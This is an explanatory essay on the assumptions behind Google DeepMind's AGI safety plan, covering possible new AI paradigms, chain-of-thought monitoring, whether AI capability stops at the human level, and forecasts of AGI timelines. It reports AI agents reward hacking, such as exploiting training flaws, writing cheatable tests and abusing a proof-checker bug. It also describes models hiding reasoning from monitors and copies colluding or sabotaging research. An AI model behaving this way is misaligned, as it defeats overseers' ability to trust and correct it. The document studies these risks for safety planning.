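In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes describes in detail how a new method could undo present safety work. He predicts a shift to "brain-like AGI", which would use the same algorithmic tricks that let people invent language, science and technology from scratch. He means a form of reinforcement learning, not brain emulation. The system would build a model of the world, use it to make plans, and judge each plan with a learned estimate of the reward it will bring. He thinks it would have more in common with MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself board games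 and video games, than with a language model. Byrnes classes brain-like AGI as machine learning, so his new paradigm would still fit Shah and colleagues' definition of the current one.

His argument depends on where an AI's abilities come from. He illustrates this with invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. Before any training, a network has a 1 in 10^50 chance of writing the correct proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, training on human or AI ratings raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Pretraining therefore multiplies the chance by 10^47, while all later training multiplies it by only 300. On this account, a language model gets most of its competence by imitating people. It also picks up human habits, including ordinary niceness, and later training mostly has to favour the good habits over the bad ones.

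A brain-like AGI would not learn by imitation. If it watched a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it would have no reason to join the queue unless it already wanted some. In the same way, it could learn how kind people behave without wanting to be kind. Its motives would come from its reward function, the code that scores what it does. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make an AI care about people. Rewarding whatever human overseers approve of wouldn't be enough, because an AI that did bad things without getting caught would earn the same reward as one that didn't do them.

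Training on human ratings would therefore no longer reliably make AI behave well. Byrnes also expects amplified oversight to fail. He doubts that developers would have a trustworthy weaker AI to start from, and he thinks spot checks would be of little use. Suppose an AI has spent six months working out a new company's strategy, learning as it goes. A supervisor reviewing one of its decisions would lack that knowledge, so checking the decision would take almost as much work as redoing the project.

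The plan's second line of defence would be less affected, because sandboxes, logs and limits on tools work on any software, however it acquired its abilities. But they would have to contain a system that nobody had managed to align, and they only help if the developer uses them. Byrnes thinks that, with better algorithms, the scale of GPT-4 or much less would be enough for AI that transforms the world. *Foom & Doom 1*, the companion post, describes the old scenario in which a small team builds superintelligence with very little computation. Safeguards at the few largest companies would not stop that team.

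Nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Byrnes wrote in June 2026 that he still basically held his view, although he regretted having said that language models would "plateau". He now says that they may keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more, just as chess programs keep getting better but aren't going to take over the world. When he announced a *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, he argued that recent AI progress had not solved the problem of reward design.

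Byrnes's prediction is hard to judge because he withholds his main reasons, fearing they could help someone build such a system sooner. The mathematical results of 2026 make it more plausible that training which starts from imitation can go far beyond human knowledge. But they don't show that a model can keep building on what it learns over months of work, an ability Byrnes thought language models lacked in 2025.

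Part of his warning applies even if language models remain the dominant method. He expects them to become more prone to deception if they get more of their ability from reinforcement learning and less from imitation. Developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning since the first reasoning models, so safety methods could gradually become less effective without a paradigm shift that would make people notice.

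### World models

LeCun, a Turing Award winner, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025, after about 12 years. He considers large language models a dead end, as *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported from a conference that July. His company, AMI Labs, is building world models instead. A world model learns, often from video, to predict how a situation will develop, and it can plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. LeCun's version, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel.

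Others share LeCun's view. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes world models as the next frontier for computer scientists who see too many limitations in language models. But the technology is still immature. In May 2026, researchers associated with LeCun published theoretical support for JEPA's training target but, according to Tech Times, also found that current models remain brittle.

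If an AI planned with abstract summaries instead of text, a monitor would have no sentences to read. Developers also couldn't count on shaping its behaviour with written principles, as they do with language models. In a 2022 design paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed giving the system a fixed, built-in cost function and having it choose the actions with the lowest predicted cost. This would help an inspector by making part of the system's goal explicit, but the programmers would still have to specify that goal correctly. As an example of how this can go wrong, Byrnes recalls a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever.

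Tests for dangerous capabilities would still work, because they measure what a system can do and don't depend on how it works. But developers might not run them. LeCun has no concerns about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). If the leading developer used his approach, it might have no safety plan like Google DeepMind's.

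### Learning from experience

Shah and colleagues base their description of the current paradigm partly on the work of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computation are the most effective in the long run. But he also criticizes language models. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, predicted that AI will learn mostly from its own actions and their results. Its rewards could come from real-world measurements, such as a student's exam results or a user's heart rate.

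Go provides a precedent for AI that learns from experience alone. AlphaGo began by studying human games, but later versions reached superhuman strength purely by playing against themselves. The leading language models of 2026 learn from both people and practice, and no system that has learned from experience alone can match them at general work.

If one did, developers could no longer rely on human judgement of each action as the main training signal, because the reward would come from the outcome. Shah and colleagues discuss a method that could still work. A trusted overseer rewards each step according to how sensible the plan behind it looks, and later results don't affect the reward. Suppose a coding agent writes its own tests and then a program to pass them. If only the final score counts, the agent can learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. An overseer who judges the tests when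 the agent writes them will give them a mediocre score because they aren't very useful, even without noticing the trick. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2025 that this kind of training can prevent such cheating in language-model agents.

However, training on approval gives up part of a major advantage of learning from experience. An AI that learns from results can discover plans that work for reasons no overseer foresaw.

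### Learning after release

Sutton and Byrnes both expect AI to keep learning while it works. Today, developers generally train a model, test it and release it with fixed weights. The model can use whatever is in its current conversation, but this doesn't change its weights. Instead, developers replace models often. OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss shows a new release about every two months in 2026, and each release gave the company a fixed system to test.

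If a model updated its own weights every day, last month's tests would have been run on a different system. Byrnes expects the changes to accumulate as the AI discovers new options and new ways of thinking about its situation, so an AI with good intentions at release might not keep them. Tests before release would then be weak evidence of safety, and any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a given use) that relied on them would be weak too.

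Developers could still use monitoring, because it runs for as long as the model does. They could also repeat their tests at intervals and return to a saved copy if the results got worse. This would work best if the model changed slowly enough for the tests to keep up.

### When AI stops reasoning in words

AI can also become harder to oversee without a change of paradigm. A monitor can read what a reasoning model writes before it answers and look for signs of cheating or deception. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which Baker and colleagues studied agents that exploited flaws in their training tasks. The agents often wrote explicitly about what they were doing, and a monitor that read this reasoning detected the cheating much better than one that saw only their actions.

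Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer. The explanation may not match the actual process, and a model might learn to hide information in the text. Shah and colleagues still expect the reasoning to be fairly legible by default, because models learn from human writing, which contains a lot of legible reasoning.

Developers could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning if they redesigned the model to pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. Shah and colleagues think such a design might perform significantly better, because words can carry only part of what the network has computed. It would still use learning and more computation, so it falls well within their paradigm.

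Monitoring a model's written reasoning can also become less useful without any redesign of the model. Written steps help a model solve problems that it can't solve in one pass through its layers. As base models improve, they can do more in a single pass and need to write less. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026. That is strong evidence that the current paradigm is continuing, but it also means that models are likely to write down less reasoning that can be monitored.

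Monitors could still check a model's actions, and developers could still restrict its access to tools. But Baker's experiment suggests that monitors would miss more if they saw only actions. Interpretability, the study of a network's internal calculations, might eventually reveal what they miss. In 2025, Shah and colleagues judged it too immature to test whether a model's explanation matched its real reasoning.

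Developers can also keep reasoning readable by avoiding designs that reason in numbers instead of words. They can also avoid penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its reasoning, since that may teach the model to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Shah and colleagues don't know how much these choices would reduce performance. If the reduction is large, a company in a close race will be tempted to give up readable reasoning, especially if its competitors already have.

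### What would be left of the plan

Shah and colleagues admit that if a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and they will have to rethink their approach fundamentally. Capability tests, sandboxes and access limits would probably carry over to most alternatives, because they work from outside the system. Methods that shape an AI's motives or interpret its reasoning depend much more on how the AI learns and thinks. Losing these methods would especially damage the plan for superintelligence, since bootstrapping has to start from an aligned AI.

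As a hedge, Shah and colleagues recommend investing in slower research that their own approach leaves out. They give three examples:

- **Agent foundations** is the theoretical study of goal-directed systems in general. Its results could apply to an AI however developers had built it.
- **The science of deep learning** tries to explain what neural networks learn and how they generalise. It would be useful for a successor to the transformer, but much less so for a system that wasn't a deep neural network.
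- **Formal methods** use mathematical proof to show that a program will never behave in certain ways. For now, such proofs are feasible only for small neural networks, although researchers might manage to verify parts of larger systems.

Byrnes would put more work into reward functions. Evolution shaped human behaviour only indirectly, through drives such as hunger, but he expects programmers to be able to write a brain-like AGI's drives themselves. He also thinks the human brain has something like a reward function for compassion, perhaps equivalent to a few dozen or a few hundred lines of code, and he is trying to work out what that code would be.

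## Does AI capability stop at the human level?

A safety plan has to allow for how capable AI could become, however developers build it. Shah and colleagues assume that progress won't stop at the level of the most capable people. If it did, someone would always be able to understand what an AI had done.

It is easy to confuse this assumption with two stronger claims:

- **No ceiling at the human level.** AI can go on improving at a task after it has matched the best person at it. Shah and colleagues assume this.
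- **No ceiling anywhere.** AI can improve without limit. They don't assume this, and it is false, because physics and logic limit every machine.
- **No ceiling that matters in practice.** AI does have limits, but they are too far above the human level to keep people in control.

Taken literally, even the weakest claim is false for some tasks. Careful adults can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. The assumption only matters for tasks that people do imperfectly, such as science, programming and strategy. The plan also depends on the room for improvement being fairly large, because an AI only slightly better than the best expert would be hardly any harder to supervise than the expert.

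### From chess engines to general systems

Machines overtook people at some tasks long ago. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and its Watson system beat two of the strongest players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Shah and colleagues also cite AlphaFold as an example, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence more accurately than the best scientists can.

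Chess shows how far past the human level a machine can go. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how player A will score against player B:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. With a 761-point advantage, the program's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−761/400)), or about 98.8%, counting a draw as half a win. The program would clearly beat Carlsen, although the two ratings aren't strictly on the same scale, because the program earned its rating against other programs and Carlsen earned his against people.

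The size of the lead matters. A program rated 20 points above Carlsen's peak would have an expected score of only 53% against him by the same formula, and a grandmaster could probably still follow most of its moves.

Chess has exact rules and a program can play unlimited practice games, so success at chess is weak evidence of what AI can do in other work. Shah and colleagues therefore add that AI systems are becoming more general. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic. OpenAI's o1 reached the 89th percentile on a set of competitive programming problems and did better than people with PhDs on a test of graduate-level science. When the paper came out in April 2025, however, the clearly superhuman systems were narrow, and the general ones were still well below expert level at many tasks.

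Shah and colleagues also looked for a principled reason why AI should stop improving once it matches the best people, and didn't find one. They admit that this evidence is "somewhat anecdotal". Their better argument is that many superhuman systems work quite differently from people, so human limits needn't apply to them. Skull size, the energy the body can spare for the brain and lifespan all limit what a person can learn. It would be a strange coincidence if entirely different limits stopped machines at the same level.

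### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, general-purpose models began to solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced on 26 October that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version was ready the next day.

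On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a very tight bound on the error of a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are up to any given number. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

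In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that develop the Lean language and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof.

These results are much better evidence for the assumption than chess is, because Claude is a general-purpose language model that people also use for writing and programming, and people had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. General systems have now gone beyond what any unaided person had achieved in at least one demanding field.

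But Claude had help proving the Riemann hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search, which began with an easier version of the problem. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The collaboration took months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models needed much less guidance for the 377 results the company released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

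AI can also help people find mistakes quickly. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

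None of this shows that AI is superhuman at managing a company or advising a government. Nor is it superhuman at every part of mathematics, which includes explaining proofs as well as finding them. Alpöge published no readable version of the proof because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked it the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced that day. People sometimes come to understand such proofs later. AI proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October, and human experts have since unpacked that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

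### Can a model learn more than its authors knew?

Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, but this need not limit them to the writers' level of ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. To predict a scientist's report of an experiment, for example, a model has to work out a result that the scientist only had to record. A model also reads about every field, which no person has time to do. And reinforcement learning rewards a model for solutions that work, whether or not a person would have thought of them.

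In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss a deeper version of the worry. This "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, from their co-author Alexander Lerchner, holds that AI trained on human writing can only recombine concepts that people have already formed. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as models get today, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

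The imagined model probably couldn't work out general relativity, but neither could a person with only the same books. Physicists reached the theory after two more centuries of observation and experiment, which the model doesn't get. An AI that could run experiments might form new concepts too. Waiting for the results would slow it down but wouldn't stop it at the human level.

The Riemann proof fits either view so far. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which suggests that the AI recombined human concepts on a scale no person could manage. The Lean and Mathlib communities say the proof also contains new ideas, but it will take time to work out how new they are. If recombination was enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an AI that can't cross the abstraction barrier could still be far better than people at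 many things. The barrier would limit certain kinds of discovery, but people would still need help to supervise the AI's work.

### When nobody can check the answer

Reinforcement learning can only improve a model if there is a way to tell its better answers from its worse ones. Lean provides one for proofs. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls it a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. There is no such test for a business strategy, a work of history or a plan for making AI safe.

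The difficulty of verifying results may already be holding AI back on open-ended tasks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. AI might therefore far surpass people in mathematics and programming while staying near the human level at work that depends on judgement.

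However, people can often recognise work that is better than their own. Many readers who could never write a great novel can recognise one. Training on human ratings would therefore stop helping at the limit of what people can judge, which is usually higher than the limit of what they can do. Some open-ended work also eventually has measurable results, such as a company's profits or whether other laboratories can repeat an experiment. But these results arrive slowly, and a model needs a great many of them to learn.

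Even automatic checks can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, who had a group of AI agents prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and then staged a boycott, but they could not stop it. If developers had rewarded these proofs, they would have trained the agents to cheat rather than to do better mathematics.

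Amplified oversight, the plan's method of using AI to help people judge AI, could supply the missing training signal for open-ended work. If it succeeds, developers can use it to train AI past the human level on such work too, so a major safety method would also remove one of the more plausible limits on capability.

If amplified oversight fails, the limit may hold, but the result could be worse. AI would become superhuman mainly at tasks that can be checked automatically, including some of the most dangerous, such as cyberattacks, where success is easy to verify. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 OpenAI result in which AI autonomously found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that could give a user more control over a computer than they should have. There is no automatic check for whether an AI is trustworthy, so the limit would hold AI back in safety research even as it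 advanced in hacking.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Some events may be so uncertain that more intelligence barely helps. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, given everything that anyone could find out beforehand. One way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is:

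p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

A perfect forecaster would say 70% and score 0.21 on average. A good human forecaster who says 60% would average 0.22. Superhuman intelligence could remove only 0.01 of that, because the remaining 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the election itself.

Persuasion may have a similar limit. What people believe and do depends partly on their loyalties, interests and experience, and even the cleverest argument may not change any of these.

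These limits apply to people as well as machines, and there is no reason the best human should always be close to them. The human forecaster in the example was only ten percentage points off, but might be much further off on a question that depended on thousands of documents. Small advantages can also add up, as they do for an investor who forecasts slightly better across thousands of trades. An AI that was no more persuasive than a skilled campaigner could still talk to millions of people at once and adapt to each of them.

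A limit on how well AI can forecast elections wouldn't limit what it can do in programming or biology. It would give people some protection against plans that depend on predicting or manipulating them, but developers would still have to supervise superhuman work in other fields.

### The limits of physics and logic

Physics limits how fast computers can run, but the limit is far above estimates of the human brain's speed. One constraint that Genewein and colleagues list is Bremermann's limit, the maximum rate at which matter can compute. For one kilogram of matter, it equals the speed of light squared divided by Planck's constant, or about 1.4×10^50 bits per second. Rough estimates of the human brain's speed are often around 10^15 operations per second. A bit isn't the same as an operation, but the gap is too large for that difference to matter.

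No real computer will come close to Bremermann's limit, so power use is a more useful comparison. A brain runs on about 20 watts. The 6-gigawatt training run that Epoch AI projected for 2030 would use as much power as 300 million brains. With that much power, computers could be far less efficient than brains and still do more computation than a single brain.

Logic and the theory of computation impose limits as well. No computer could play provably perfect chess by searching every possible game, because there are far too many games. But a program doesn't have to be perfect to beat Carlsen. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that a proof that nobody can solve a problem exactly may not matter much if a good approximation takes little computation to find.

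There is also a theoretical upper bound on intelligence itself. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by how well it does on average across every task that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. In symbols, the score of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ is a task, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit therefore halves the task's weight in the score. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the best expected results.

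No computer can run AIXI exactly. Some programs approximate it and improve with more computation, but the simplest versions need so much more computation for each gain that they are of little practical use. The theory shows that there is a maximum and that nothing special happens at the human level, but not how close a practical system could get to that maximum. Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI will level off around the human level, at least if one counts what large groups of AI systems can do together.

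### Limits outside the machine

A highly intelligent AI would still have to wait for slow real-world processes. Genewein and colleagues point out that many experiments in biology or economics run in real time because nobody can simulate them accurately enough, and that building things takes time and energy.

Kapoor and colleagues expect slow-moving people and organisations to hold back the transformation of society more than AI's capabilities will. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and opposed treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. On this view, AI might become superhuman at many tasks and still take decades to change most of the economy.

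Slow adoption is plausible for changes that need many people's cooperation. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on a new system. But an attacker who uses AI to break into a power company doesn't need the company to adopt anything, and a misaligned system can sabotage research inside the laboratory that built it without being adopted elsewhere. Slow adoption would therefore delay many of the benefits of superhuman AI more than the worst harms. Kapoor and colleagues don't rely on slow adoption alone, and they want society to put much more effort into becoming resilient.

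### Supervising work that people can't follow

People alone can't supervise superhuman systems, and Shah and colleagues think that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on safety. They expect researchers to start by using AI tools to speed up their own work, then gradually hand over increasingly complex research and engineering tasks. They expect this transition to raise risk, because progress will be fast and people will have to make important decisions quickly. The handover also requires AI to be good at safety research, which isn't guaranteed.

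People will therefore need efficient ways to check work that they didn't do and may not fully understand. The Riemann proof is an encouraging example. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was short enough to read. Computers could then check the 17 million lines of the proof, so nobody had to understand the argument to be confident that it was correct.

The same method won't work for most safety questions, because nobody knows how to write "this system will not cause severe harm" as a precise mathematical statement. A formal check can also give people false confidence in an explanation. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written one. A reader who trusted the written proof because the Lean version had passed would have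 trusted an unchecked argument. Amplified oversight could have the same problem, since it depends on AI explaining its work to people.

### If there is a human ceiling after all

Supervision would be much easier if AI could never do better than the best people. Developers could always settle a difficult case by asking an expert, who could understand any single piece of the AI's work given enough time. Tests in which people look for ways around the safeguards would also be more reliable, because the AI couldn't invent an attack that the best human attackers couldn't. And the plan would no longer depend on a chain of ever more capable systems, each aligning its successor.

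The amount of work to check would still be a problem. A million copies of an AI with the abilities of a human expert, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do the work of ten million experts. If checking a piece of work took a tenth as long as doing it, checking everything would take a million full-time reviewers. A company with a thousand reviewers could check 0.1% of the work.

Copies are also less independent than people. Someone on a human team may notice a colleague's mistake or refuse to take part in a fraud, but identical copies tend to share blind spots and goals. If one were misaligned, the others probably would be too, so having them check one another would provide less protection than it seemed to.

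A large group of human-level systems might even count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. They still find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would fall short of that.

Developers would therefore still need AI monitors to sort through the output and pass suspicious cases to people. Most of the tools Shah and colleagues propose for superhuman AI would also be useful for this. If AI does stop at the human level, some work on judging superhuman ideas will have been unnecessary. If a developer wrongly relied on a ceiling, its human reviewers would keep approving work they no longer understood. The first mistake would do much less harm, so it makes sense to plan for superhuman AI even without being sure it is possible.

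### A plan for the 99th percentile

Shah and colleagues plan for superhuman AI only up to a point. Their example is Exceptional AGI, which has to match the 99th percentile of skilled adults, a level still within the human range. A plan for this level alone would hardly need to assume that AI can surpass humans. They also extend amplified oversight to systems moderately more capable than their overseers, but leave superintelligence for later.

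Their position is consistent if AI passes through the levels in between slowly enough for developers to see what is coming. If AI capability doesn't stop at the human level, human supervision won't be enough for long, but gradual progress would give developers time to replace it. If the time between Exceptional AGI and superintelligence turned out to be short, the plan would be of little use when the danger was greatest.

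AI also reaches each level in some fields before others. In 2026 it produced mathematics that no person had managed to, whether or not it matched the 99th percentile of skilled adults at most other work. A developer who waited for Exceptional AGI before preparing to supervise superhuman work would already be too late in mathematics.

Albanie, Allan Dafoe and Legg, who helped write Google DeepMind's plan, also helped write *From AGI to ASI*, which explores the stage that the plan defers. The paper describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence but leaves open how to keep such systems safe and aligned.

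## How uncertain is the arrival date, and what should a plan do about it?

A safety plan has to be ready before the AI it is meant for, so planners need some idea of how long they have. Shah and colleagues assume that nobody knows the arrival date and that a broad range of dates is plausible. The range includes short timelines, in which someone builds Exceptional AGI before the end of this decade.

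This assumption is easy to defend because it only requires an early date to be plausible. If there is a 10% chance of Exceptional AGI by 2030, a developer with nothing ready by then has a 10% chance of facing it unprepared. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Mowshowitz disputes other parts of the plan but strongly agrees with this assumption.

If the arrival date is really uncertain, late dates must be plausible too, as Filan suggested to Albanie. If AGI arrives early, a plan will need defences that are almost ready now, while a later arrival leaves time for research that might produce better ones. A plan therefore has to divide its effort between preparing existing defences and doing that research.

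### How forecasters arrive at a date

One method is to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, then predict when developers will be able to afford it. The mathematician I. J. Good tried this in 1970. He combined an estimate of the brain's size with the trend towards smaller electronic components, and predicted an intelligent machine in 1993, give or take ten years.

Ajeya Cotra published a much more detailed forecast in 2020. It used the human brain as a guide to the computation required, then projected how quickly algorithms would improve and computation would get cheaper, and how much anyone would spend on a single training run. Cotra's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, was 2052. Two years later Cotra revised it to 2040.

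Nobody knows how much computation human-level AI needs, but this matters less than one might expect while computation is growing quickly. The time until developers can afford a large enough training run is:

years = log(required computation / largest run today) / log(yearly growth)

Shah and colleagues cite fourfold yearly growth in training computation and an estimate that better algorithms double the value of that computation every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. Combined, the two give about 11-fold growth a year. At that rate, a millionfold error in the estimate of required computation moves the predicted date by less than six years. If growth fell to twofold a year, the same error would move it by 20 years. A forecaster who expects scaling to slow down should therefore give a later and much wider range of dates.

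Another method is to ignore the details of AI and ask how long researchers usually take to reach comparably ambitious goals. Tom Davidson used such reference classes in 2021 and gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. Laplace's rule, which Filan applied to the current paradigm, is similar. These estimates are a useful check on enthusiasm, but they deliberately leave out what present AI can do.

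Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers on when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate answer for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey (45 years away), 2060 in 2022 (38 years) and 2047 in 2023 (24 years).

Forecasters can also extend a trend until it reaches a level that they think would indicate AGI. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI scenarios and forecasts, tried this with revenue in its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025). It put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, close to the output of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave this result only limited weight because revenue trends often change and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate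 AGI.

By August 2026 the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate how long the gain in speed takes to double. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes an engineer 1.5 times as fast, a gain of 0.5, and that the gain doubles every six months. The gain is then 2 after one year, making the engineer three times as fast, and 8 after two years, making the engineer nine times as fast. The forecaster still has to decide how large an uplift would mean the company no longer needed its engineers.

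### What forecasters expected in late 2026

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their predicted arrival dates much earlier, partly because new measurements suggested that AI was already speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's new forecast. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI about three years earlier (Croxton, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

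Two other forecasts are later. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave one in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events).

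| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
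| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert median 2050, superforecaster median 2047, if it happens this century |

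The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They would be wrong if governments or companies agreed to a pause, even if the group had judged the technology correctly.

Some of these forecasts are compatible because they concern different events. A company could automate its own AI research years before AI could do every office job. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also requires more than 90th-percentile skill. The AI has to outperform professionals at that level on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, in every such occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Exceptional AGI has to match the 99th percentile, but only on "a wide range" of tasks and with no limit on cost, so it could well arrive first.

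The Forecasting Research Institute's dates also assume that this AI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that it existed. If that happens, the experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to separate questions don't have to fit together exactly.

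The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before most of that year's mathematical breakthroughs. The gap between its answers and the November forecasts may have narrowed since.

But forecasters also disagree even when they are predicting the same event. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil puts it at 20%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research with a roughly fixed supply of chips, which neither a better definition nor a larger survey would settle.

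A safety plan may also need to be ready before any of the events in the table. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the arrival of a capability from several later events, including a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point could come well before anyone outside the laboratory sees AI replace human workers. A developer's deadline for securing a model is the day the model first exists inside the company.

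### How good earlier forecasts were

Early AI forecasts were often far too optimistic. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Shah and colleagues cite a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who collected 95 AI predictions and couldn't distinguish those of experts from those of non-experts. Many of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. The median answer was 24 years away both in the 2023 survey of researchers and among the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2026. The two groups were asked about different events, but the similar answers may partly reflect a habit of predicting that AI is about that far away.

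Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

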